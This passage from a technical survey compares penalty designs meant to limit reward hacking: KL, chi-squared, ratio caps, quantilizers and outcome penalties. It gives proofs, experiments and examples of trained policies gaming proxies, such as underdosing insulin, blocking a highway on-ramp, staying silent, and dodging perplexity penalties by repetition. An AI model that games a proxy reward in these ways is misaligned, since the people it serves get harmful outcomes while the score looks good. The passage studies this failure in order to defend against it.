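In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use a Bayesian learner's open-mindedness as a safeguard. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but initially believes that a large loss, −*L*, is possible. In familiar situations it has learned not to expect the loss. After an unprecedented event it can't rule the loss out, so its expected reward falls and control passes to a trusted mentor. If *L* is large enough, the agent never triggers a given simple event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the *L* required, and their upper bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety rises in proportion to *L*. The agent is not computable, and it avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones.

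*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a more concrete rule, under which the agent acts alone only in states close to ones it has already asked about.

### Do neural networks behave like the ideal imitator?

The theorem requires an imitator that stays uncertain in unfamiliar situations, and neural networks sometimes do the opposite. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies reference policies trained on expert demonstrations of simulated robot tasks. Each policy predicted a normal distribution over movements. Away from the demonstrations, the variance shrank toward zero, so the policy was most confident where it had no data.

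This makes the KL penalty far too strong in those places. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². A difference of 0.1 between the means gives a divergence of 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 50 nats when σ is 0.01. The penalty then forces the new policy to copy the reference's worst guesses, and training becomes unstable.

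Averaging several networks did not solve the problem, and neither did setting a minimum variance. Rudner and colleagues got better results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. On a task in which a robot hand opens a door, they kept the mean predictions the same and changed the variances. Policies succeeded at most 20% of the time when trained with the networks' variances and nearly 100% of the time when trained with the Gaussian process's.

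That remedy loosens the penalty in unfamiliar states so that the policy can explore them. This is useful in a simulator where the reward for opening the door is reliable, but Cohen and colleagues warn about this freedom when the human model is unreliable in those states. A more accurate estimate of uncertainty makes the penalty better for learning, but for safety the system also needs an alternative to exploration when uncertainty is high.

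Language models seem closer to the ideal imitator than Rudner and colleagues' networks were, at least in the teacher experiment, where Mixtral left enough probability on silence for the policy to exploit. Ebtekar and Cohen also cite work suggesting that large networks succeed partly because they approximate Solomonoff induction. But the experiment did not test the most worrying step of the theorem, which concerns behaviour that is simple to describe only because it maximizes reward. Silence is simple regardless of reward. Solomonoff induction ignores how long a program takes to run, so an instruction to search for the best plan counts as simple even if the search would take centuries. A real network does a limited amount of computation per token and can't predict the result of a search it can't carry out. Cohen and colleagues judged the systems of 2024 too weak to show the full failure, but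 this limit protects less as base models get better at planning.

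## Do other measures of distance give stronger guarantees?

Some distances limit the damage that a KL penalty allows from heavy-tailed errors. A limit on the chi-squared divergence works if the errors have a finite variance under the reference policy, and a cap on the probability ratio works if they have a finite mean. But both also do more than a KL penalty to keep the policy from giving good answers that the reference policy rarely writes.

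### What each distance requires of the errors

Let ρ(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which training changed an answer's probability. Many distances, called f-divergences, average a convex function *f* of this ratio under the reference policy. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses the whole family, which includes both directions of KL. The function is ρ log ρ for the standard KL penalty, (ρ − 1)² for chi-squared and ½|ρ − 1| for total variation distance. For large ratios, chi-squared grows with the square of ρ, KL grows only slightly faster than ρ, and total variation grows in proportion to ρ. Faster growth means a larger penalty for making a rare answer many times more likely.

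Let *X* be the human model's error, with mean μ and variance σ² under the reference policy. The trained policy's expected error is the reference average of ρ*X*. Since ρ averages to one, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(\rho-1)(X-\mu)] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(\rho-1)^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[(X-\mu)^2]} = \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

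The proof for a ratio cap is shorter still. If errors are never negative and ρ is at most *M* for every answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\rho X] \le M\mu$$

Neither proof needs the exponential averages on which the KL bound depends.

| Limit on | What the errors need under the reference policy | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, *T* | A fixed range of width *B* | Expected error rises by at most *BT* |
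| KL divergence, *K* | A finite average of *e*^(*aX*) for some *a* > 0 | Rises by at most σ√(2*K*), if sub-Gaussian with parameter σ |
| Chi-squared, χ² | A finite variance σ² | Rises by at most σ√χ² |
| Largest ratio, *M* | A finite mean μ, and no negative errors | Is at most *M*μ |

The Rényi divergences, which Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments, connect the last three rows. They approach KL as the order falls to 1, equal log(1 + χ²) at order 2, and approach the logarithm of the largest ratio as the order grows. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy-Schwarz, gives a bound at order α if the errors have a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). This means the eleventh powers of the errors must have a finite average at order 1.1, but only the squares must at order 2.

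The earlier example with a *t*⁻³ error tail shows how much the choice matters. Each row describes a policy that raises the expected error by about 1.5:

| Cutoff | KL (nats) | Total variation | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.01 | 100 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 10¹² |

These errors have a variance of 0.75, so no policy can gain 1.5 with a chi-squared divergence below 1.5²/0.75, or 3.

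Chi-squared fails in the same way as KL once the variance is infinite. With a *t*^(−1.5) tail, the same construction raises the expected error by about 3, while its chi-squared divergence falls from 0.08 to 0.01 to 0.001 as the cutoff moves through the same three values. A ratio cap still works in this case because the largest ratio rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

When the variance is finite, though, chi-squared often gives the more informative bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* shows that best-of-*n* sampling has a chi-squared divergence of at most (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1), or about 499 for *n* = 1,000. With the *t*⁻³ errors, this divergence limits the rise in expected error to about 19, compared with an actual rise of 12. The ratio bound only guarantees that the expected error stays below 1,500.

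### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the ratio cap into a method for choosing actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent. A 1% quantilizer makes the top 1% of actions 100 times more likely than they are in the reference distribution and never picks the rest, so no ratio exceeds 100.

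The proof for ratio caps applies to any nonnegative cost, including one nobody has thought of. A 1% quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as the reference policy does, so if the reference policy destroys a user's files once in a million tasks, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. It also earns the highest proxy reward possible under the cap, because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows. No looser rule can give the same guarantee for every cost, because if a policy made one action more than 100 times as likely, a cost that fell only on that action would rise more than 100-fold.

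A ratio cap also limits how far a policy can amplify an imitator's small mistakes. Under a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy could always produce a behaviour that the imitator shows in one conversation in 22,000. A 1% quantilizer that chooses among whole conversations would produce it in at most one conversation in 220, on average.

However, the cap has to cover the whole task. A system that separately takes the top 1% at each of ten decisions can make a particular sequence of decisions 10²⁰ times more likely. To keep the total ratio below 100, each decision could raise the likelihood by an average factor of only about 1.6. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games for similar reasons.

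The guarantee also assumes that the proxy's mistakes are mainly overestimates. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the true reward as the proxy plus an unmeasured part. If that part is never positive and averages at least −*k* under the reference policy, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction *q* has an expected true reward at most *k*/*q* below its expected proxy reward. If the unmeasured part can be large in both directions, its average may look harmless only because great benefits offset great harms, and the quantilizer may then keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey proved that only plain imitation keeps a guarantee when the unmeasured part has no limit in either direction.

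Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading proxy rewards. In one, a pinball game, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and Carey assumed the designer would not want this. Each quantilizer learned to imitate the highest-scoring share of recorded human play. The quantilizers got more true reward than reinforcement learning on all three tasks, but they mostly did not beat an imitator trained on all the recordings. Only the 1% quantilizer on a hopping task clearly did. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Lack of data may partly explain this, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games.

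### How chi-squared cancels the reward model's error

A chi-squared penalty doesn't impose a hard cap, but it does make large ratios much more expensive than KL does. If training maximizes the proxy reward minus (β/2)χ², the best policy is

$$\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. An answer's ratio grows in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. In the earlier three-answer example, where the reward model scores invented citations 5 by mistake and the clear answer 1, the difference is large:

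| Limit | Vague | Clear | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 53.8% | 36.8% | 9.4% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.5 | 22.4% | 67.3% | 10.3% |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

All three policies invent citations about equally often, but the last two give the clear answer far more often. The clear answer appears at most 37% of the time under the KL penalty at any β, but up to 85% of the time under chi-squared.

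Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why chi-squared suits a learned reward model. Suppose the developers fit the model to comparisons between answers from the reference policy, and let ε be its root-mean-square error on such answers. (Strictly, ε measures the error in score differences between two answers, since a constant added to every score doesn't matter.) Define a policy's coverage coefficient as

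$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = 1+\chi^2$$

A larger coefficient means that the comparison data cover the policy's answers less well. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the reward model can overrate the policy by at most ε√*C*. The penalty grows with *C* itself, so it eventually overtakes the overrating:

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}-\frac{\beta}{2}C_\pi \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

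The left side is a quadratic in √*C* that peaks where √*C* = ε/β, so the overrating that remains after the penalty is at most ε²/(2β), however far the policy moves. A KL penalty can't cancel the overrating this way, because KL is at most log *C*, which grows more slowly than √*C*.

The same reasoning gives a guarantee about true reward. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the penalized proxy reward and π\* any policy to compare it with. Writing *J* for expected true reward,

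$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}+\frac{\beta}{2}C_{\pi^*}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

With β = ε/√*C*, where *C* is the coefficient of π\*, the right side is 2ε√*C*. If ε is 0.05 and the reference policy gives an excellent answer a quarter of the time, a policy that always gives that answer has a coefficient of 4, and the trained policy falls short of it by at most 0.2 points. If the reference policy gives the excellent answer only 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100 and the limit is 1 point, which guarantees nothing when rewards are between 0 and 1.

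The data therefore need to cover only the policy one hopes to match, whereas guarantees for ordinary DPO require coverage of every policy that training might reach. But choosing the ideal β requires knowing the coefficient of the unknown good policy, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues don't know how to find that β from data. A β chosen without this knowledge gives a weaker guarantee, proportional to *C* instead of √*C*.

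### A one-line change to DPO

Their algorithm, χPO, needs no separate reward model. It takes the DPO loss and replaces each log-ratio with

$$\phi(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho$$

It also clips the resulting difference between the two answers' implied rewards. The added ρ comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because pure chi-squared can set an answer's probability to zero, as at the 85% peak in the example above, and DPO's derivation requires every probability to be positive. The best policy under the combined penalty can multiply an answer's probability by at most roughly 1 + *R*/β, where *R* is the range of rewards, while KL alone allows *e*^(*R*/β). For *R* = 5 and β = 0.5, those factors are 11 and 22,026.

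The paper gives an example in which every KL weight works badly. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5. Two rare answers, worth 1 and 0, each have a probability of 1/(2*n*), and a fourth answer, also worth 0, has the remaining probability. With *n* = 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. In that case, the reward model may swap their values and still fit the data. If it does, no KL-penalized policy has a true value above about 0.42, while the best policy under the χPO penalty reaches about 0.48. Neither method can learn which rare answer is good, but χPO can stay closer to the safe answer.

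The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty. Its bound grows exponentially with the range of true rewards. Huang, Zhan and colleagues proved that if people's preferences don't come from a single score, for example because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on coverage of the best policy.

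They tested χPO by training a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO was much more robust when training ran too long or the penalty weight was too small. But at the standard DPO setting, in the first row, the difference was within the noise. The same β also kept χPO much closer to the reference policy in KL, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

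Developers can also apply a chi-squared penalty without retraining. In best-of-*n* sampling, drawing more answers takes more computation and optimizes harder against the reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes a sampling method that targets the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. Developers set β separately from the number of samples, so they can draw more samples without loosening the limit.

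### Total variation boosts only the top-scoring actions

Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. Moving one percentage point of probability from one action to another adds the same amount to this distance whether the second action was common or unheard of, so a policy with a limit on the distance uses all of it to favor the actions with the highest proxy reward. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the reference policy are those that maximize expected proxy reward. This holds even if the reference policy perfectly imitates trusted people.

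The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the constrained policy raised the probability of an action that wasn't optimal. Moving a little of that extra probability to an optimal action would raise the expected reward without increasing the distance, so the original policy could not have been the best one within the limit.

In the three-answer example, a limit of 0.1 produces 60% vague answers, 11% invented citations and 29% clear answers, which is the same share of clear answers as under the reference policy. If the reference policy never invented citations, the constrained policy could still do so 10% of the time. Any finite limit on KL, chi-squared or the probability ratio would prevent this, because the constrained policy would have to give zero probability to anything the reference policy never does.

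### What stronger limits cost

A ratio cap limits discoveries as well as exploits. If the reference policy finds an excellent proof once in a million attempts, a cap of 100 allows it at most once in 10,000. The problem is worse for long answers because ratios multiply across tokens. If training makes each token of a 400-token answer 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 300 million times more likely. A harmless change of style can exceed any cap tight enough to block a rare exploit.

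Chi-squared is also hard to measure. The natural estimate averages ρ over the policy's own answers and subtracts one, so a single rare answer can dominate it. In the *t*⁻³ example with a cutoff of 10,000, the true value is 10,000, but a batch of 1,000 answers will usually contain none of the boosted ones, so the estimate will be close to zero. Quantilizers and best-of-*n* avoid this problem by sampling from the reference policy, though they can only choose among answers it produces.

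None of these distances helps with mistakes that are already common under the reference policy. In the earlier variant of the three-answer example, the reference policy invents citations 29% of the time and gives the clear answer 1% of the time. The quantilizer and the chi-squared penalty from the table would then produce invented citations every time, and the KL penalty would produce them 83% of the time. Going from 29% to 100% multiplies the probability by only 3.4, which a cap of 10 allows.

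## Should the penalty apply to actions or to outcomes?

For a system that acts over many steps, a penalty on outcomes can catch harm that a penalty on actions misses, because small changes at each step can add up to a very different result. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two penalties are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee for outcome penalties and found that they did better than action penalties in all four of their multi-step environments. But the guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy already reaches.

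### A little less insulin at each step

One of their environments simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. A controller monitors the patient's blood sugar and sets the insulin dose. The true reward measures health risk, but the proxy reward prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy stayed close to the reference policy's choices, giving slightly less insulin at each step. But blood sugar depends on all the earlier doses, and the patient's typical levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

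An action penalty compares the two policies' choices in the same state and averages the result over the states that the trained policy visits:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, D\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here *s_t* is the state at step *t*, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. If the patient's blood sugar is already dangerously high, the penalty depends on what dose the reference policy would give at that level. It doesn't account for how rarely the reference policy would have let the level get so high.

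An outcome penalty instead compares occupancy measures, here the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\right]$$

A policy's average reward is the average of the reward function over the policy's occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same average reward under any reward function.

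### What a correlated proxy guarantees

As in their definition of reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Writing *r* > 0 for the correlation, *R* for the true reward, *R̃* for the proxy, *J* for a policy's average reward and σ for a standard deviation under the reference policy, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r$$

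In their traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which is correlated with the goal when the cars drive as people do. A policy trained only on speed stops a car on the on-ramp permanently. Highway traffic then flows faster because nobody merges, but the drivers behind the stopped car never arrive. The definition of a correlated proxy permits this failure because it requires the correlation only in states that the reference policy visits.

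A learned reward model meets the definition if it is accurate on the reference policy's behaviour. If its mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. For example, a typical error of half the true reward's standard deviation gives a correlation of at least 0.75.

For any policy that visits only states and actions the reference policy also visits, the theorem states that

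$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

The proof measures both rewards in standard deviations from their reference averages, then subtracts *r* times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has a variance of 1 − *r*² under the reference policy. Moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − *r*²)χ²), by the earlier chi-squared bound. Any further rise in the proxy has to come from a rise in the true reward.

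If the correlation is 0.6 and the policy has raised the proxy by one standard deviation, the guaranteed gain in true reward is (1 − 0.8√χ²)/0.6 standard deviations. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, this is 0.33. The gain falls to zero at a divergence of about 1.56, and beyond that the theorem doesn't exclude a loss. The useful range is narrow, because no policy can raise the proxy by one standard deviation with a divergence below 1. The range is wider for a better proxy. With a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain stays positive until the divergence reaches 5.3, and with 0.99, until about 50.

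Training can therefore maximize the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃√(1 − *r*²). A policy that beats the reference policy on this objective also has a higher true reward. But such a policy may not exist. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the theorem can't certify any improvement.

### Why action penalties lack this guarantee

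They also proved that penalties on action distributions give no comparable guarantee. For any correlation below 1, any f-divergence between the policies' action distributions and any penalty that increases with that divergence, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference policy on the penalized objective but has a lower true reward.

The proof uses an environment with four states, which could describe a factory run by a controller. The proxy agrees with the true reward 80% of the time, and during that time the controller's choices have no effect. In the other 20%, the rewards depend on a pump. While the pump works, the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1, because the pump uses electricity. Once it burns out, the true reward is permanently −1 and the proxy is permanently 1. The overall correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.6.

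At each step, the reference policy has a 1% chance of overloading the working pump, and the trained policy has a 2% chance. With γ = 0.99, this difference raises the average proxy reward by 0.066 and lowers the average true reward by the same amount. The average action KL is only 0.00026 nats, so the penalty weight would have to exceed about 250 to cancel the gain in proxy reward. If the probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2% and γ is 0.999, the gain is almost unchanged, but the action KL is ten times smaller. The outcome penalty deducts 0.8 × √0.022, or 0.119, in both cases, which is more than the gain, so training would reject the change.

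The theorem does not rule out an action penalty working in a particular environment. A large enough penalty weight would protect any given version of the pump, but no single weight would protect every version.

Much of the trouble with penalizing actions comes from averaging the penalty over steps. The KL divergence between occupancy measures can't exceed the discounted total of the action KL, but that total is 100 times the average when γ is 0.99. A policy that makes one lasting change, like the teacher that learned to stay silent, incurs most of the penalty at the start and earns extra proxy reward at every later step.

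### Results in five environments

Besides glucose and traffic simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues used a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political damage from restrictions, a language model, and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the traffic, glucose and pandemic simulators, the reference policies imitated existing behaviour: a standard model of human driving, a conventional insulin controller, and a mix of hand-written and real government strategies. They estimated the outcome divergence by training a classifier to tell the learned policy's behaviour from the reference policy's.

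The researchers trained policies with a range of penalty weights and five random seeds per weight. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight for each chi-squared penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
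| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – |
| Proxy, penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

The result is clearest in the glucose environment, where none of the 21 action penalties the researchers tried (seven with chi-squared and 14 with KL) had a median above the reference policy's. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions beat the reference at three of its seven weights. In the grid world, it scored 9.17, compared with 6.24 for the action penalty and 5.86 for the reference.

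In traffic, the action penalty did nearly as well as the best outcome penalty. This is probably because blocking the on-ramp requires a choice human drivers almost never make, so the problem is visible in the actions themselves.

These figures overstate how well every method would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best weights using the true reward, which developers don't have. In the glucose task, for example, raising the weight on states and actions from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the score from −47.5 to −113.3, well below the reference policy's score. In theory, a heavier penalty should keep the policy closer to the reference, so training evidently did not maximize the intended objective.

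The text experiment compared only chi-squared with KL. A reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. Chi-squared scored slightly higher, at 16.94 against 16.81. GPT-4o-mini also compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. The median win rates were close, at 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL, but one of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of its comparisons.

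### Single replies and agents with tools

The text column has no separate outcome penalty because the two penalties coincide there. The prompt comes from a dataset, so the chatbot's policy has no influence on which prompts it gets. In the ratio of the two occupancy measures, the probability of the prompt cancels:

$$\frac{\mu_\pi(x,y)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)} = \frac{P(x)\,\pi(y|x)}{P(x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

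This holds for every f-divergence. For KL, it also holds when each token counts as a separate action, as long as the action penalty is a discounted total and not an average. The state is then the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce.

*Turn-PPO* (2025) treats a single reply as one isolated choice, but models tool use over several turns as a sequence of states that the agent's actions change. Laidlaw and colleagues expected action and outcome penalties to diverge once developers trained language models on multi-turn tasks like these.

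The penalty has changed little. *TRACE* (2026) gives a common objective for tool-using agents, which applies a KL penalty to the complete record of a task, including what the tools return. A tool responds to a given command the same way whichever policy issued it, so its probabilities cancel, leaving the total KL over the agent's own tokens. *E3-TIR* (2026) likewise computes its training loss only on the agent's outputs.

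If the whole record counts as the state, this total is already an outcome penalty, even when the tools behave randomly. Action and outcome penalties differ when the state instead records facts about the world, such as which files exist. Two differently worded commands can leave the same files, and an action penalty then counts a difference that doesn't affect the outcome.

An action penalty can also be too weak. Suppose the reference policy deletes an important folder once in 100,000 steps and the trained policy does so once in 1,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.0036 nats per step, but over a 500-step task the chance of losing the folder rises from 0.5% to 39%. The total action KL is about 1.4 nats, so a penalty weight of 0.1 deducts only 0.14 points. The chi-squared divergence between the final outcomes is about 30, so with a correlation of 0.6, the proxy would have to rise by 4.4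 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

### Good outcomes that the reference policy never reaches

An outcome penalty applies equally to unfamiliar good outcomes and unfamiliar bad ones. If an improvement requires a state that the reference policy never visits, the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. In the pandemic environment, even the better of the two outcome penalties in the table closed only 16% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward, compared with 86% in the glucose environment. This may be partly because the reference strategies rarely reached the best outcomes.

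Opryshko and colleagues tested the objection in grid worlds. In each one, they trained a safe starting policy, a policy that hacks the proxy, and a policy that maximizes the true reward. They found that in many cases, no weight on an occupancy penalty would rank the policy that maximizes the true reward above both of the others.

For example, suppose the good policy gains 2 points of proxy reward at a divergence of 4, and the hacking policy gains 5 points at a divergence of 6. The good policy beats the safe one only if the weight is below 0.5, and it beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above 1.5, so no weight makes it the best of the three. Training might still find a different policy that makes a smaller improvement, since this example compares only three fixed policies.

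### Rare states and missing features

Heavy-tailed errors also defeat a KL penalty on outcomes, because the construction of Kwa and colleagues works with rare states too if the policy can act to reach those states more often. A chi-squared penalty needs only a finite variance, but developers still have to estimate it. A state with a loss of 1,000 that occurs once in a million steps adds as much to the variance as ordinary variation with a standard deviation of 1. A sample of 10,000 independent states would miss it 99% of the time. The measured correlation could then be high even though the proxy was wrong about the state that matters most.

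Developers also have to decide what a state includes, and leaving something out can only reduce the measured divergence. If the state of a file system is just the number of files, a policy that deletes a folder and creates the same number of empty files looks familiar. If each state instead includes the full history, almost every state is unique, and harmless differences in wording count as differences in outcome.

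In the experiments, leaving actions out of the comparison improved the pandemic score from −11.17 to −10.68 but removed nearly all of the penalty's benefit in traffic. The theorem supports leaving them out only if neither reward depends on the action.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If *g* is the gain in proxy reward and both rewards are in standard deviations, the worst possible change in true reward is

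$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})-g^2}$$

Subtracting *g*² removes the part of the divergence that the policy needed to achieve its proxy gain, so the penalty covers only the excess. With a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of 1, the two guarantees compare as follows:

| Chi-squared divergence | Laidlaw and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
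| 1.25 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 1.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

The newer bound guarantees more at small divergences but reaches zero at the same point, so it doesn't extend how far the policy can safely move from the reference.

In experiments on the same five environments, the new method greatly improved the worst case. Measured in standard deviations of true reward, it rose from about −19,600 to −268 in traffic, from −27.5 to −1.7 in glucose and from −1.84 to −0.10 in text. But the reference policy scores exactly zero on this measure, so keeping it would have done better on the method's own objective. Results were positive only when Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features in the proxy. A variant built on that assumption guaranteed gains of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in pandemic, but both turned negative when the true reward could also depend on features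 missing from the proxy.

The older method earned a higher true reward than the new one in traffic, text and the grid world. But in the pandemic environment it scored −12.84, below both the reference policy's −12.01 and the new method's −11.01.

Both methods need a value for the correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and using the lower end of the confidence interval. If 100 independent samples show a correlation of 0.6, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. Using 0.46 instead of 0.6 lowers the divergence at which the guarantee for a proxy gain of one standard deviation vanishes from 1.56 to 1.26. In their traffic experiment, Liu and colleagues trained with nine values for the correlation, from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy with a higher true reward than the reference.

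## Can we test directly whether the human model knows an input?

Developers can test the input itself, and the better tests flag answers that the human model is more likely to misjudge, but even these tests are imprecise. In the clearest measurement, a reward model judged most of the flagged answers correctly and misjudged about a quarter of the unflagged ones.

In principle, a penalty based on such a test would fix the mismatches described earlier. For example, when the raters compared only English answers, it would penalize the fluent Portuguese ones that a KL penalty allows.

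But unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error. A reward model may correctly score an answer in a format it has never processed, and it may overrate invented citations that look like thousands of genuine ones.

### Why high likelihood does not mean familiar

The obvious test is to fit a generative model to the training inputs and penalize any new input to which it assigns a low likelihood. For the assistant, developers could train a language model on the answers that raters compared, then deduct points for high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model.

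Experiments with images exposed a serious flaw in this idea. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood the model assigned to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to pictures from SVHN, a set of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood, the photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, which makes the density 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for the unfamiliar pictures.

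Two other kinds of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood. The gap was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have helped. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give the photographs a higher likelihood than the house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem as most common when the new data are "simpler" than the training data.

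This is a bad way for a penalty to fail, because an optimizer could avoid the penalty by making its answers simpler. For example, a language model can easily predict a sentence that has just appeared several times, so an answer that keeps repeating itself will tend to have low perplexity.

### The most likely input is not a typical one

Part of the explanation is that in many dimensions, samples may almost never fall near the point where the density is highest. Take a normal distribution with 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every coordinate is 0, and is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher there than at a typical sample. But the squared distance of a sample from that point is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so samples lie about √3072, or 55.4, away, and nearly all fall between 53 and 58.

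The same thing happens with discrete sequences such as text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But so many sequences have roughly 600 heads that the tosses almost always produce one of them.

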